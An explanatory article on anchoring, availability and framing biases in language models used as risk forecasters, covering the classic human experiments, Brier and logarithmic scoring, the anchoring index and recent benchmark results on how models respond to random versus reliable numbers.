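# Anchoring and availability biases in language models used as risk forecasters

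## What are anchoring, availability and framing, and what is a language model forecaster?

Anchoring, availability and framing effects are systematic errors of judgment. Psychologists described them in people in the 1970s, and researchers now test for them in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anchoring occurs when an estimate shifts towards a number or judgment stated before it. Availability bias is judging an event likely because examples of it come easily to mind. The counterpart in a language model is judging an event likely because its training text or prompt mentions it often. A framing effect occurs when a judgment changes because the same facts are described differently.

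These errors matter because people now ask language models how likely an event is, how urgently a patient needs care, or how dangerous another AI system may be. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a cognitive bias in a model as a systematic, reproducible deviation from the correct answer in tasks where one can compute that answer. It argues that such biases are worth looking for because models learn from text that people wrote, which reflects human habits of judgment throughout. No one can compute the correct answer to a question about future risk when it is asked, so bias is harder to demonstrate in a forecast than in a quiz.

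### Three experiments on people

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100 (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974). The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in a group that got 10 from the wheel and 45% in a group that got 65. Anchors 55 points apart produced median estimates 20 points apart, an anchoring index of about 0.36 (0 means the anchor has no effect and 1 means people adopt it as their estimate). Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

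The wheel is the important part of the design because nobody could reasonably take its number as a hint, whereas a participant could if an experimenter just asked whether the figure was above or below 65%. The explanation in *Judgment under Uncertainty* is that people start from whatever value is at hand and adjust away from it, usually not far enough. Tversky and Kahneman called such rules of thumb "highly economical and usually effective", but said they lead to predictable errors.

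The availability experiment closest to risk forecasting is by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), who asked people how often various causes kill Americans. Participants thought that accidents took about as many lives as disease, when disease took about fifteen times as many. They put homicide roughly level with stroke, which killed about eleven times as many people. Newspapers report killings and crashes but mostly not strokes, so violent and accidental deaths come to mind more easily. Part of the pattern arises because people tend to overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones regardless of news coverage, which Lichtenstein and colleagues also saw in their data.

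Tversky and Kahneman published the standard framing experiment in 1981. They asked participants to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of that group chose the certain option.

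### What has replicated

Anchoring of the wheel-of-fortune kind is among the more reliable findings in psychology. In the first Many Labs project (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues reran thirteen well-known effects with several thousand people around the world. On four estimation questions, anchoring was at least as strong as in the original study. The framing effect in the disease problem also replicated, at about half its original size. Later surveys reproduced the misjudged death rates attributed to availability, but it remains unclear whether ease of recall caused the errors, because the errors alone are not evidence of their cause.

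Findings about incidental anchors, which are nearby numbers that nobody asks the participant to think about, have replicated much less well. In the original 2008 experiment, people predicted higher sales for a phone when its model name was P97 than when it was P17. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat this finding. In the larger one, the difference between groups was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. The other study, by David Shanks and colleagues (2020), did find robust anchoring of the ordinary kind. According to FORRT's *Seemingly incidental anchoring*, they concluded that anchoring is limited to situations in which people have to think explicitly about the anchor. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* lists two large preregistered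 studies that found no sign of an effect from numbers flashed too briefly for people to see consciously.

Some claims about what strengthens or weakens anchoring have also failed to replicate. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* reports replications in which anchoring was robust, but forewarning people about it made no reliable difference. The size of the effect also depends on the task. The evidence collected in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects* suggests that anchoring has a real but small effect on the prices at which people say they would buy or sell something. So the evidence for anchoring in humans is strong when someone has to compare a number with the answer, but weak when the number just happens to be in view.

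### How a language model produces a forecast

A language model by itself only continues a text. A developer turns it into a forecaster by writing a program around it, which can be quite short. Metaculus, a platform where people forecast public events, runs tournaments for such programs ("bots") and enters dozens of simple ones of its own. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, its analysis of a tournament in early 2026, each of these simple bots generally searches the news for material on the question, puts a summary of it into a prompt of about thirty lines, runs the model on that prompt five times, and submits an aggregate of the five answers. For yes-or-no questions, a common aggregate is the median, which Metaculus also uses to pool a team's forecasts.

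The prompt casts the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview. It contains the question, some background, the exact criteria for a "yes", the news summary and the date. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". The prompt also reminds the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The last line of the answer is a probability between 0 and 100%. Any part of the prompt can introduce bias. For example, the question's wording may influence the answer, the news summary may give some stories too much prominence, and either may contain someone else's estimate.

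Stronger systems use more elaborate versions of the same steps. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several copies of a model research the question independently, each choosing its next search based on the results of the last. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among the copies and runs further searches to resolve them. Finally, a statistical correction pushes the probability away from 0.5, because Alur and colleagues found that models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. For example, an event that deserves 0.85 may get 0.6. They also found that single runs are unstable, for reasons that include a missed piece of evidence and "over-anchoring to an incorrect base rate".

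Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, has the model keep a running record of its current probability and the main evidence on either side as it searches. This improved accuracy with two Gemini models and made their separate runs agree much more closely on market questions. It did not help GPT-5.4, and Murphy does not know why. As a side effect, the model's own earlier probability is in the prompt at every later step.

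### Scoring a forecast

Suppose someone forecasts whether each of ten rivers will flood in a given spring, and three of them do. The base rate, meaning how often events of this kind happen, is 0.3. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who answers 0.3 for every river is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the rivers flood, but these forecasts are not much use because they don't separate one river from another. Another forecaster might answer 0.6 for five rivers, three of which flood, and 0 for the other five, which all stay dry. These forecasts are just as well calibrated and far more informative.

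The Brier score captures the difference. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. The constant forecast of 0.3 scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. The better forecaster scores (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.12. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

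The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. If someone believes that an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$, the score they should expect is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term does not depend on the reported probability, and the second is zero only when $p = q$. If $q$ is the true probability, the second term is also the amount that a bias adds to the score. For example, if an irrelevant number pulls the constant forecaster from 0.3 to 0.5 on every river, the score worsens by 0.2 squared, from 0.21 to 0.25. Because the error is squared, even a large relative error about a rare disaster has little effect on the score. If the true risk is 1% and an anchor raises the forecast to 5%, the forecast overstates the risk fivefold but adds only 0.0016 to the score, which would be too small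 to distinguish from noise in most benchmarks.

These scores can be compared with the score a forecaster would get by always answering with the base rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the wording of questions from the betting site Polymarket, with no search. On questions that resolved after the cutoff date they set for training data, always answering with the base rate would have scored about 0.216. Four Claude models, all since superseded, did slightly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192, and the smallest model in the test did worse than the base rate. Much of a good system's skill presumably comes from the information it retrieves.

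### How accurate the best systems are in late 2026

With search and good engineering, the best systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 a system from the company Cassi AI and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) on ForecastBench, a running benchmark. In an earlier round, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the institute extrapolates from a human baseline dating from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake, but the complaint is fair.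 Metaculus has humans and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots in summer 2026 by 0.26 points per question. This means the professionals put about a quarter of one percent more probability on what happened, a difference well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Market prices remain harder to beat. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 442 ForecastBench entrants that scored worse than the market price they were given, and none that clearly beat it.

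Despite parity on these benchmarks, experts who spoke to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the chance of a crash. Alexander also notes that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one. A good average score also doesn't show that a system resists anchors, because the developers of a tournament bot choose what goes into its prompt and have good reason to keep random numbers out.

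### When a number should move a forecast

An anchor is uninformative if it has no connection with the outcome, like a number from a wheel. Seeing it doesn't change the probability of the event, so a forecaster, human or machine, who has already weighed everything else makes an error by moving towards it. An informative anchor, such as a market price or an expert's estimate, does change the probability, and a forecaster who ignored it would be discarding evidence. The two kinds of anchor can look alike in a prompt, since both are numbers near a question.

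Market prices and other crowd forecasts belong in the informative group. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, which found that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Murphy deliberately puts the market price into the prompt "as an anchor", which substantially improves accuracy on market questions. Copying the price outright isn't ideal, though. The system that Alur and colleagues built was less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, but combining its forecasts with the market's, and so moving only partway from the market price, was more accurate than using the market alone.

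Suppose a model's estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.42 after it is shown the number 0.50. If the 0.50 came from a random number generator, we can tell that the shift is a mistake without knowing the outcome. If it was a market price, the shift could be too large, too small or about right, and we would need the outcomes of many such questions to tell which.

Much real context falls between useful evidence and an arbitrary anchor. A price may be a week old. An expert's estimate may rest on the same articles that the model has already retrieved, so moving towards it counts the evidence twice. A base rate is excellent evidence when it describes the right class of events, but Alur and colleagues saw single runs misled by base rates for the wrong class. Availability is similarly ambiguous, because common events do generate more reports than rare ones, so the volume of coverage is weak evidence of frequency.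 Framing is less ambiguous. If two descriptions state the same facts, the probability should be the same under both, unless the choice of words reveals something the writer knew.

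## How can these biases be measured when the true probability is unknown?

A researcher can test whether an irrelevant number changes a language model's forecast without knowing the true probability. Suppose the question is how likely a cyberattack is to close a major European port for more than a week next year. The researcher asks it once after a sentence reporting that a random number generator produced 5, and once after the same sentence with 60. The true probability is the same both times, so if the model answers 12% after the low number and 23% after the high one, at least one answer is off by at least 5.5 percentage points, which is half the gap between them.

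This also puts a lower limit on the loss of accuracy. A forecast's error adds its square to the expected Brier score, and the average of the two squares is smallest if the true probability is halfway between the two answers. So the errors raise the expected Brier score by at least 0.055², or about 0.003, on average.

The argument only works for uninformative anchors, since a shift towards an informative one, such as a market price, need not be an error. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tests whether models distinguish between these cases by presenting the same numbers both as the output of an unrelated random number generator and as figures from a reliable source. However, the "reliable" figures were all wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that could already answer correctly would be right to ignore them.

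### Controls and the noise floor

A control prompt without the anchoring number shows what the model answers when that number can't influence it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) creates this control by replacing the number, which appears in an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine, with a string of Xs that takes up as many tokens (the fragments in which a model reads text). It keeps the rest of the sentence because deleting it would also change the prompt's length and wording.

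Each version has to be run many times, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked four older models the same questions about future events five times each. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0 or 100%, so a five-point shift is stronger evidence of a real effect at 3% than at 50%. Reruns are still needed when the randomness setting, called temperature, is zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that rounding errors and unannounced model updates can still change the answer, and that a model can look more stable than it is if the provider stores an answer and returns it whenever the same prompt comes in.

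A shift in a model's forecasts means little unless it is clearly larger than the noise floor, which is how much the answers differ between reruns of an identical prompt. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an unchanged grader, a language model that scores other systems' output, moved the total score by only about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), an estimated effect of +23.3 percentage points became −9.3 when the researchers repeated a nominally identical run. That paper's rule is to report a difference only if it exceeds the measured noise plus a margin.

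Researchers who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers don't need to sample. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) compares that whole distribution after the original low and high anchors, 10 and 65, in the African countries question. Many commercial services don't expose these probabilities in full, so most studies rely on repeated runs.

### The anchoring index

The usual measure of anchoring comes from a 1995 study of people by Jacowitz and Kahneman, *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*:

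$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median after high anchor} - \text{median after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

In the port example, the index is (23 − 12) / (60 − 5) = 11/55 = 0.20, so the answers moved a fifth as far as the anchors did. If the control runs had a median of 15%, each anchor's effect can also be calculated separately. The low anchor pulled the answer down 3 percentage points out of a possible 10, or 0.30, and the high anchor pulled it up 8 out of a possible 45, or 0.18.

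The choice of anchors affects the index. If two batches of identical prompts have medians 2 points apart, noise alone produces an index of 0.04 with anchors 50 points apart, but 0.20 with anchors 10 points apart. Anchors so extreme that the answers stop following them also make the index misleadingly small. To choose anchors, Jacowitz and Kahneman first collected estimates from a group that saw no anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. This is hard to do with a language model, which may give nearly the same answer every time, leaving too little spread for percentiles to be useful. Jhang used questions with known answers and set the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5.

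*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) ran each question 100 times per anchor. It counted anchoring as "obvious" if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4, the bottom of the 0.4 to 0.6 range it cites for people. The port example would not qualify, although the forecast was nearly twice as high with the high anchor as with the low one. The study also takes the absolute value of the index, which is questionable because a model that moves away from an anchor gets the same score as one that moves towards it, and random variation can never produce a negative score.

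For quantities such as distances or populations, Jhang replaces every number in the formula with its natural logarithm:

$$\frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

The logarithmic anchoring index treats doubling and halving as equal shifts. Suppose the true value is 100, the anchors are 10 and 1,000, and the estimates are 50 and 200. The ordinary index is 150/990, or 0.15, and depends mostly on the high estimate. The logarithmic index is ln 4 / ln 100, or 0.30.

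The logarithmic form is also useful for small probabilities. If a model forecasts 1% after an anchor of 5% and 6% after an anchor of 60%, the ordinary index is 5/55, or 0.09, which looks like strong resistance to anchoring. The logarithmic index is 0.72, and it is the better guide for a question about a rare disaster, where a sixfold change in the stated risk could change a decision.

### Asking for success and failure separately

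Another paired test needs no anchor. A researcher asks for the probability that something succeeds and, in a separate run, for the probability that it fails. The answers should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 such pairs about matters like whether a student will pass an exam, ran each 5 to 10 times per model, and defined

$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) - (100 - P(\text{failure}))$$

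A positive Skew is called optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. A model that puts success at 70% and failure at 15% has a Skew of 70 − (100 − 15) = −15.

With the brackets removed, skew equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, the amount by which the two answers exceed 100. Swapping the answers doesn't change it, so a model that puts success at 15% and failure at 70% also scores −15. Skew therefore detects answers that add up to too much (overclaiming) or too little (underclaiming), but it can't show optimism by itself. If the true chance of success is 50%, answers of 70% for success and 15% for failure are too hopeful on both questions, yet they count as pessimistic. Answers of 90% and 10% would be even more hopeful but would score zero.

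Cho and Koshiyama also report two components, the average success answer minus 50 and the average failure answer minus 50, which add up to the Skew. GPT-5.4-mini has a Skew of +13.1, made up of +7.3 for success and +5.8 for failure. Its average answers for both were above 50%, which is hard to describe as optimism, and Cho and Koshiyama call this pattern "compound overclaim". The components measure distance from 50, which may not be the true probability. A success component of +7 would be accurate if the situations described turned out well 57% of the time, but no one can check this because the scenarios are invented.

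The benchmark includes 15 control items that state the probability outright, such as an admission rate of 25%. Every model reported the stated figure correctly, which suggests that the mismatches come from estimating the probability rather than from an inability to subtract.

Probability theory supplies other checks of this kind. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). If a model's answers break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the true probabilities are. But a model can pass without being accurate, since one that answers 50% to everything satisfies the rule and has a Skew of zero. Zhu and Griffiths therefore included rules with more terms on one side, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) = P(A or B), which such a model would fail. All four of their models deviated most on these rules, as people do.

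### Why accuracy scores can hide a bias

Researchers can score forecasts once the outcomes are known, but the Brier score is poor at detecting bias about rare events. A forecast of 6% for a true risk of 1% worsens the expected score by 0.0025, the same amount as a forecast of 55% for a true probability of 50%. The first forecast overstates the risk sixfold, while the second error would hardly matter.

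The logarithmic score separates them better. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and like the Brier score it rewards honest reporting. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected cost of the error is

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This comes to about 0.033 for the 6% forecast and 0.005 for the 55% forecast. The drawback is that the penalty has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so a single surprise can decide a ranking.

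A simpler check is to compare the number of events a model's forecasts imply with the number that occur. Forecasts of 6% on each of 1,000 questions imply about 60 events, but only about 10 will occur if the true risk is 1%. This check requires many resolved questions about rare events, which don't exist for catastrophic risks.

### How a 30-bias test suite builds its items

The paired design scales up easily. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models, all since superseded, for 30 biases. For each bias, they wrote a control template and a treatment template with gaps. GPT-4o filled the gaps for 200 management scenarios, five times per scenario, which produced 30,000 tests in total.

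In one anchoring item, the model plays a marketing manager who chooses what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service on social media, from eleven options between 0% and 100%. The treatment version begins with the question, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" The program generates the 87, but the model isn't told this, so a manager might reasonably take the question as a hint about what is normal. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, participants saw the number come from a spin, so they had no reason to treat it as a hint. The marketing item also calls for a decision rather than an estimate, so there is no true value to compare the answer with.

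In the availability item, the model reads a description of an event and estimates the probability of a particular outcome. The treatment version adds one recent example of that outcome. The example is a reasonable stand-in for ease of recall, but it is also evidence. When the prompt includes no base rate, a careful forecaster would raise the estimate a little, and the test can't distinguish that adjustment from an overreaction.

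The scores run from −1 to 1. The most common form divides the difference between the two answers by the larger one, so a rise from 70% to 80% scores 0.125, a rise from 20% to 30% scores 0.33, and a rise from 0 to 10%, the smallest possible step, scores 1. These scores are not anchoring indices and shouldn't be compared with the human range of 0.4 to 0.6.

Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in half the tests and included a baseline that chose options at random. The baseline's scores average about zero, as they should. But their absolute values average 0.54, higher than those of any real model (0.32 to 0.41). So a large absolute score may reflect erratic answers more than bias.

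### What can make a test misleading

An anchor can't shift a model's estimate much when the model can already answer the question correctly. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, measured an anchoring index of zero for one open model on known facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. Neither result is strong evidence about forecasting, because the first may only reflect good recall, and in the second case the anchor was the only information available, so following it may have been reasonable. Before running the main experiment, Jhang screened for questions the models could already answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash answered too many correctly, so Jhang dropped their anchoring results from the formal tests. Trivia questions that could measure anchoring in older models are becoming useless for current ones.

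Tests based on famous experiments can also mislead, because training data describe both the set-up and the expected result. Bose ran each experiment in its textbook form and in a rewritten form with invented content, with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. The clearest result came from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives a wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines. The open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed 83% of the time on the textbook version and 39% on the rewritten one. A study that used only prompts naming the experiment would have reported a strong effect of social pressure, when the model may only have been imitating the published finding.

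Missing answers can distort results too. The smallest Llama model in the suite by Malberg and colleagues looked surprisingly unbiased, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests. One of the base models that Cho and Koshiyama tested gave a readable answer only 11% of the time. They also leave out answers of exactly 50, which they treat as refusals, though this changed no model's Skew by more than 1.3 points. For bounded answers, Jhang checks the worst case by filling each gap with 0 or 100, whichever would weaken the finding more. One of twelve positive results, a finding on hindsight, failed this check even though only one of its 90 items had incomplete data.

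A large number of runs can also hide how few questions were tested. A thousand runs of one question give a precise result for that question but very little information about others. Bose released 41,904 calls and acknowledges that they are not independent samples. It is better to compute the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, as Jhang does, so that only new questions can narrow it.

Even with enough questions, the result may depend on choices that seem minor. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) ran an anchoring test in 2,430 versions that differed in the model, system prompt, distance of the anchor, way of presenting it, question and treatment of outliers. The anchoring indices ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could pick versions that show human-like anchoring, none or the reverse, and each extra version costs only pennies.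 Vaccaro proposes publishing the prompts, models, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting data. Jhang did so in October 2026 and also set 0.10 beforehand as the smallest index worth caring about.

A last problem arises when researchers test models on past events and tell them to pretend they don't know what happened. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did much better on questions that had resolved before their training ended than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap, even though the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned anything after the cutoff. In one comparison on identical questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data did not, scored 0.204.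 The two models did about equally well on later questions. A leaked outcome could also make a model look resistant to anchors, because it would in effect be recalling a fact.

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, uses a pair of prompts to detect such leaks. In the first, the model is told that today is 15 May 2005, given the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked to forecast the interest rate a year later. It is told to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except those figures. The second prompt changes only the date, to February 2030. A model that obeyed the instruction should produce the same spread of forecasts for both. A second test moves the knowledge cutoff to May 2005, the date of the forecast, so it can also detect whether the model benefits from background knowledge about 2005 that it could not have about its own future.

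Eliseev and Seleznev tested three models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1), and none passed either test. A model could fail without a leak, because it might react to the date itself. To check this, they moved the cutoff to August 2025, near the models' release, and varied the fake date up to 2035, which generally changed the forecasts much less. A leak could also go undetected if it affected both forecasts equally. Tests for anchoring and framing can avoid leaks by using questions about events that haven't happened yet, because comparing two answers doesn't require knowing the outcome.

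## Do language models anchor on numbers that carry no information, and why?

Most of the language models that researchers tested up to 2025 shifted some of their estimates towards irrelevant numbers. Some newer models hardly react to a number if the prompt says it is random. However, these results come mainly from factual questions, and the models already knew many of the answers, so the results are weaker evidence about forecasting than they first appear.

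### Early experiments

Suri and colleagues (2023) found that random anchors influenced GPT-3.5's estimates. Jones and Steinhardt (2022) had earlier used human biases as a guide to where language models might fail. They altered existing prompts to provoke errors and judged anchoring mainly by how much the model's accuracy fell. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) takes its questions and hints from a dataset on anchoring in people. The hints are facts, expert opinions or irrelevant information. In one example, the model forecasts a share price for next Tuesday after reading either the highest or the lowest price from last Tuesday. Both prices are informative, so only the irrelevant hints can show a clear error. Jhang reports that Lou and Sun saw anchoring persist in stronger GPT models, even when the prompt told the model to ignore the hint.

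### Comparison questions and slot machines

SynAnchors, the question set from *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, introduces numbers in two ways. In 60 questions, the model first classifies the answer as higher or lower than a given figure and then estimates it. For example, it classifies the number of fjords in Norway as above or below 2,500 before estimating that number. The other 40 questions begin with an unrelated statement, such as that a slot machine stopped on 114, followed by a request for an estimate, such as the weight of a pelican. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions from a few examples, and people filtered the drafts and looked up the true values.

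The study ran eleven models, all since superseded. These six show the pattern:

| Model | Average anchoring index, comparison questions | Comparison questions with obvious anchoring | Slot-machine questions with obvious anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
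| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

Larger models and those trained to reason before answering did better in both tests, but their advantage was much greater with the slot machine. This difference matters because the figure in a comparison question might be a hint, while the slot machine's number clearly isn't.

The slot-machine figures probably overstate anchoring in the weaker models. The study counted a question as anchored if the answers with and without the statement differed significantly and by more than 20% on average. It ignored the direction of each difference when calculating that average, so erratic answers raise it, and a consistent shift away from the number also counts as anchoring. At the other end of the table, Qwen3's 5% is two questions out of 40, which is as many as would pass the significance test by chance if the slot machine had no effect.

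### The same number from a random or a reliable source

Jhang's November 2026 experiment keeps the question and the number fixed and changes only the number's stated source, either a random number generator or a reliable reference. Jhang considers the closest precedent to be AnchorBench (Borjigin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and tests several ways anchors can enter a prompt.

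Thirty of the 50 factual questions come from SynAnchors, and Jhang wrote the other 20. The anchors are too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. When the anchor comes from the random source, the prompt asks whether the answer is higher or lower than that number, much as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

The table gives the average logarithmic anchoring index, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column shows how often each model gave the right answer without an anchor, in 20 trials on a separate set of similar questions.

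| Model | Index, random number | Index, "reliable" source | Already knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) | 80% |
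| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) | 15% |

Estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved towards the random numbers, but moved nearly halfway towards the same numbers when the prompt called the source reliable. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort is the only configuration whose interval for random numbers excludes zero. Its index of 0.03 is tiny and means that its estimates were about 3% higher after the high anchor than after the low one, although the high anchor was 125% higher than the low one.

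The interval around Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 includes zero, so the model may not have anchored on the random number at all, even though 0.95 would mean almost complete adoption. The same model apparently moved away from numbers from a reliable source, which is hard to explain except as noise. Small models often guess wildly, and the index magnifies this because the two anchors are close together. If two guesses at the same quantity differ tenfold by chance, that question alone gets an index of ln 10 / ln 2.25, or 2.8. The result for gpt-oss-120b is no more informative, since its interval runs from almost complete movement away from the number to almost complete adoption.

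The commercial models' average indices may understate how much they anchor on unfamiliar questions, because they could already answer many of the questions in SynAnchors. The questions had been checked in 2025 to confirm that models could not answer them at the time. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 was unaffected by the random number on the 70% of questions it could already answer, an average index of 0.10, the top of its interval, means its index on the rest could be as high as about 0.3. That is not far below the 0.36 that Tversky and Kahneman found in people with the wheel of fortune. For GPT-6.1 Sol, which could answer more of the questions, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.4.

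But knowledge can't be the whole explanation. If GPT-6.1 Sol had moved towards the "reliable" figures only on the 20% of questions it didn't know, its index on those would have had to average more than 2, far overshooting the anchors. The model much more likely gave up some correct answers because a supposedly reliable source contradicted them. A number could therefore shift its answers even on questions it knew, although the random numbers didn't.

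Another of Jhang's experiments supports this on questions with no answer to look up. Models read about 32 everyday decisions, such as choices about insurance add-ons and software settings, and estimate the probability that one of two options is better for the person concerned. Some prompts state that one option has already been selected at random. Switching the preselection from one option to the other changed the average probability by less than 1.5 percentage points in all six configurations, although the estimate for Qwen3-8B is imprecise. Switching an independent adviser's recommendation changed it by about 50 to 72 points. These models clearly distinguish a random selection from an informed one, at least when the prompt states that the selection was random. But a preselected option isn't a number, so this doesn't establish how they would treat a random percentage.

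Jhang's only test with random anchors and probability answers was a small pilot on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B. The questions concerned two groups with known rates, so the right answers could be calculated. When the prompt asked for several weighted estimates from 0 to 100, GPT-4o-mini's combined estimate was 3.3 percentage points higher after the high anchor than after the low one. This average covers only four problems, and the model is now old.

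### How strong should the pull be?

A simple statistical model shows what determines the anchoring index. Suppose that a forecaster, before seeing the anchor, believes that a quantity is about $m$, with uncertainty in the shape of a normal distribution. Statisticians define precision as 1 divided by the variance, so a confident belief has high precision. Let the precision of this belief be $\tau_m$. Now suppose that the forecaster treats the anchor $a$ as a noisy measurement of the same quantity, with precision $\tau_a$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible value $x$ is then proportional to

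$$\exp\left(-\frac{\tau_m (x-m)^2}{2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\tau_a (a-x)^2}{2}\right)$$

The new best estimate is the value of $x$ that makes this largest. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives $\tau_m(x-m) = \tau_a(a-x)$, and therefore

$$x = m + w(a-m), \qquad w = \frac{\tau_a}{\tau_m+\tau_a}$$

The estimate moves a fraction $w$ of the way from the original belief to the anchor. Estimates made after a high anchor and a low anchor therefore differ by $w(a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}})$. Dividing this difference by the gap between the anchors gives the anchoring index, which equals $w$, the precision of the anchor divided by the total precision. The same derivation with logarithms throughout gives the logarithmic index.

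In the earlier port example, the model answered 15% without an anchor and had an anchoring index of 0.20, which corresponds to a belief four times as precise as the anchor. The formula predicts answers of 13% after the low anchor of 5% and 24% after the high anchor of 60%, close to the model's actual answers of 12% and 23%.

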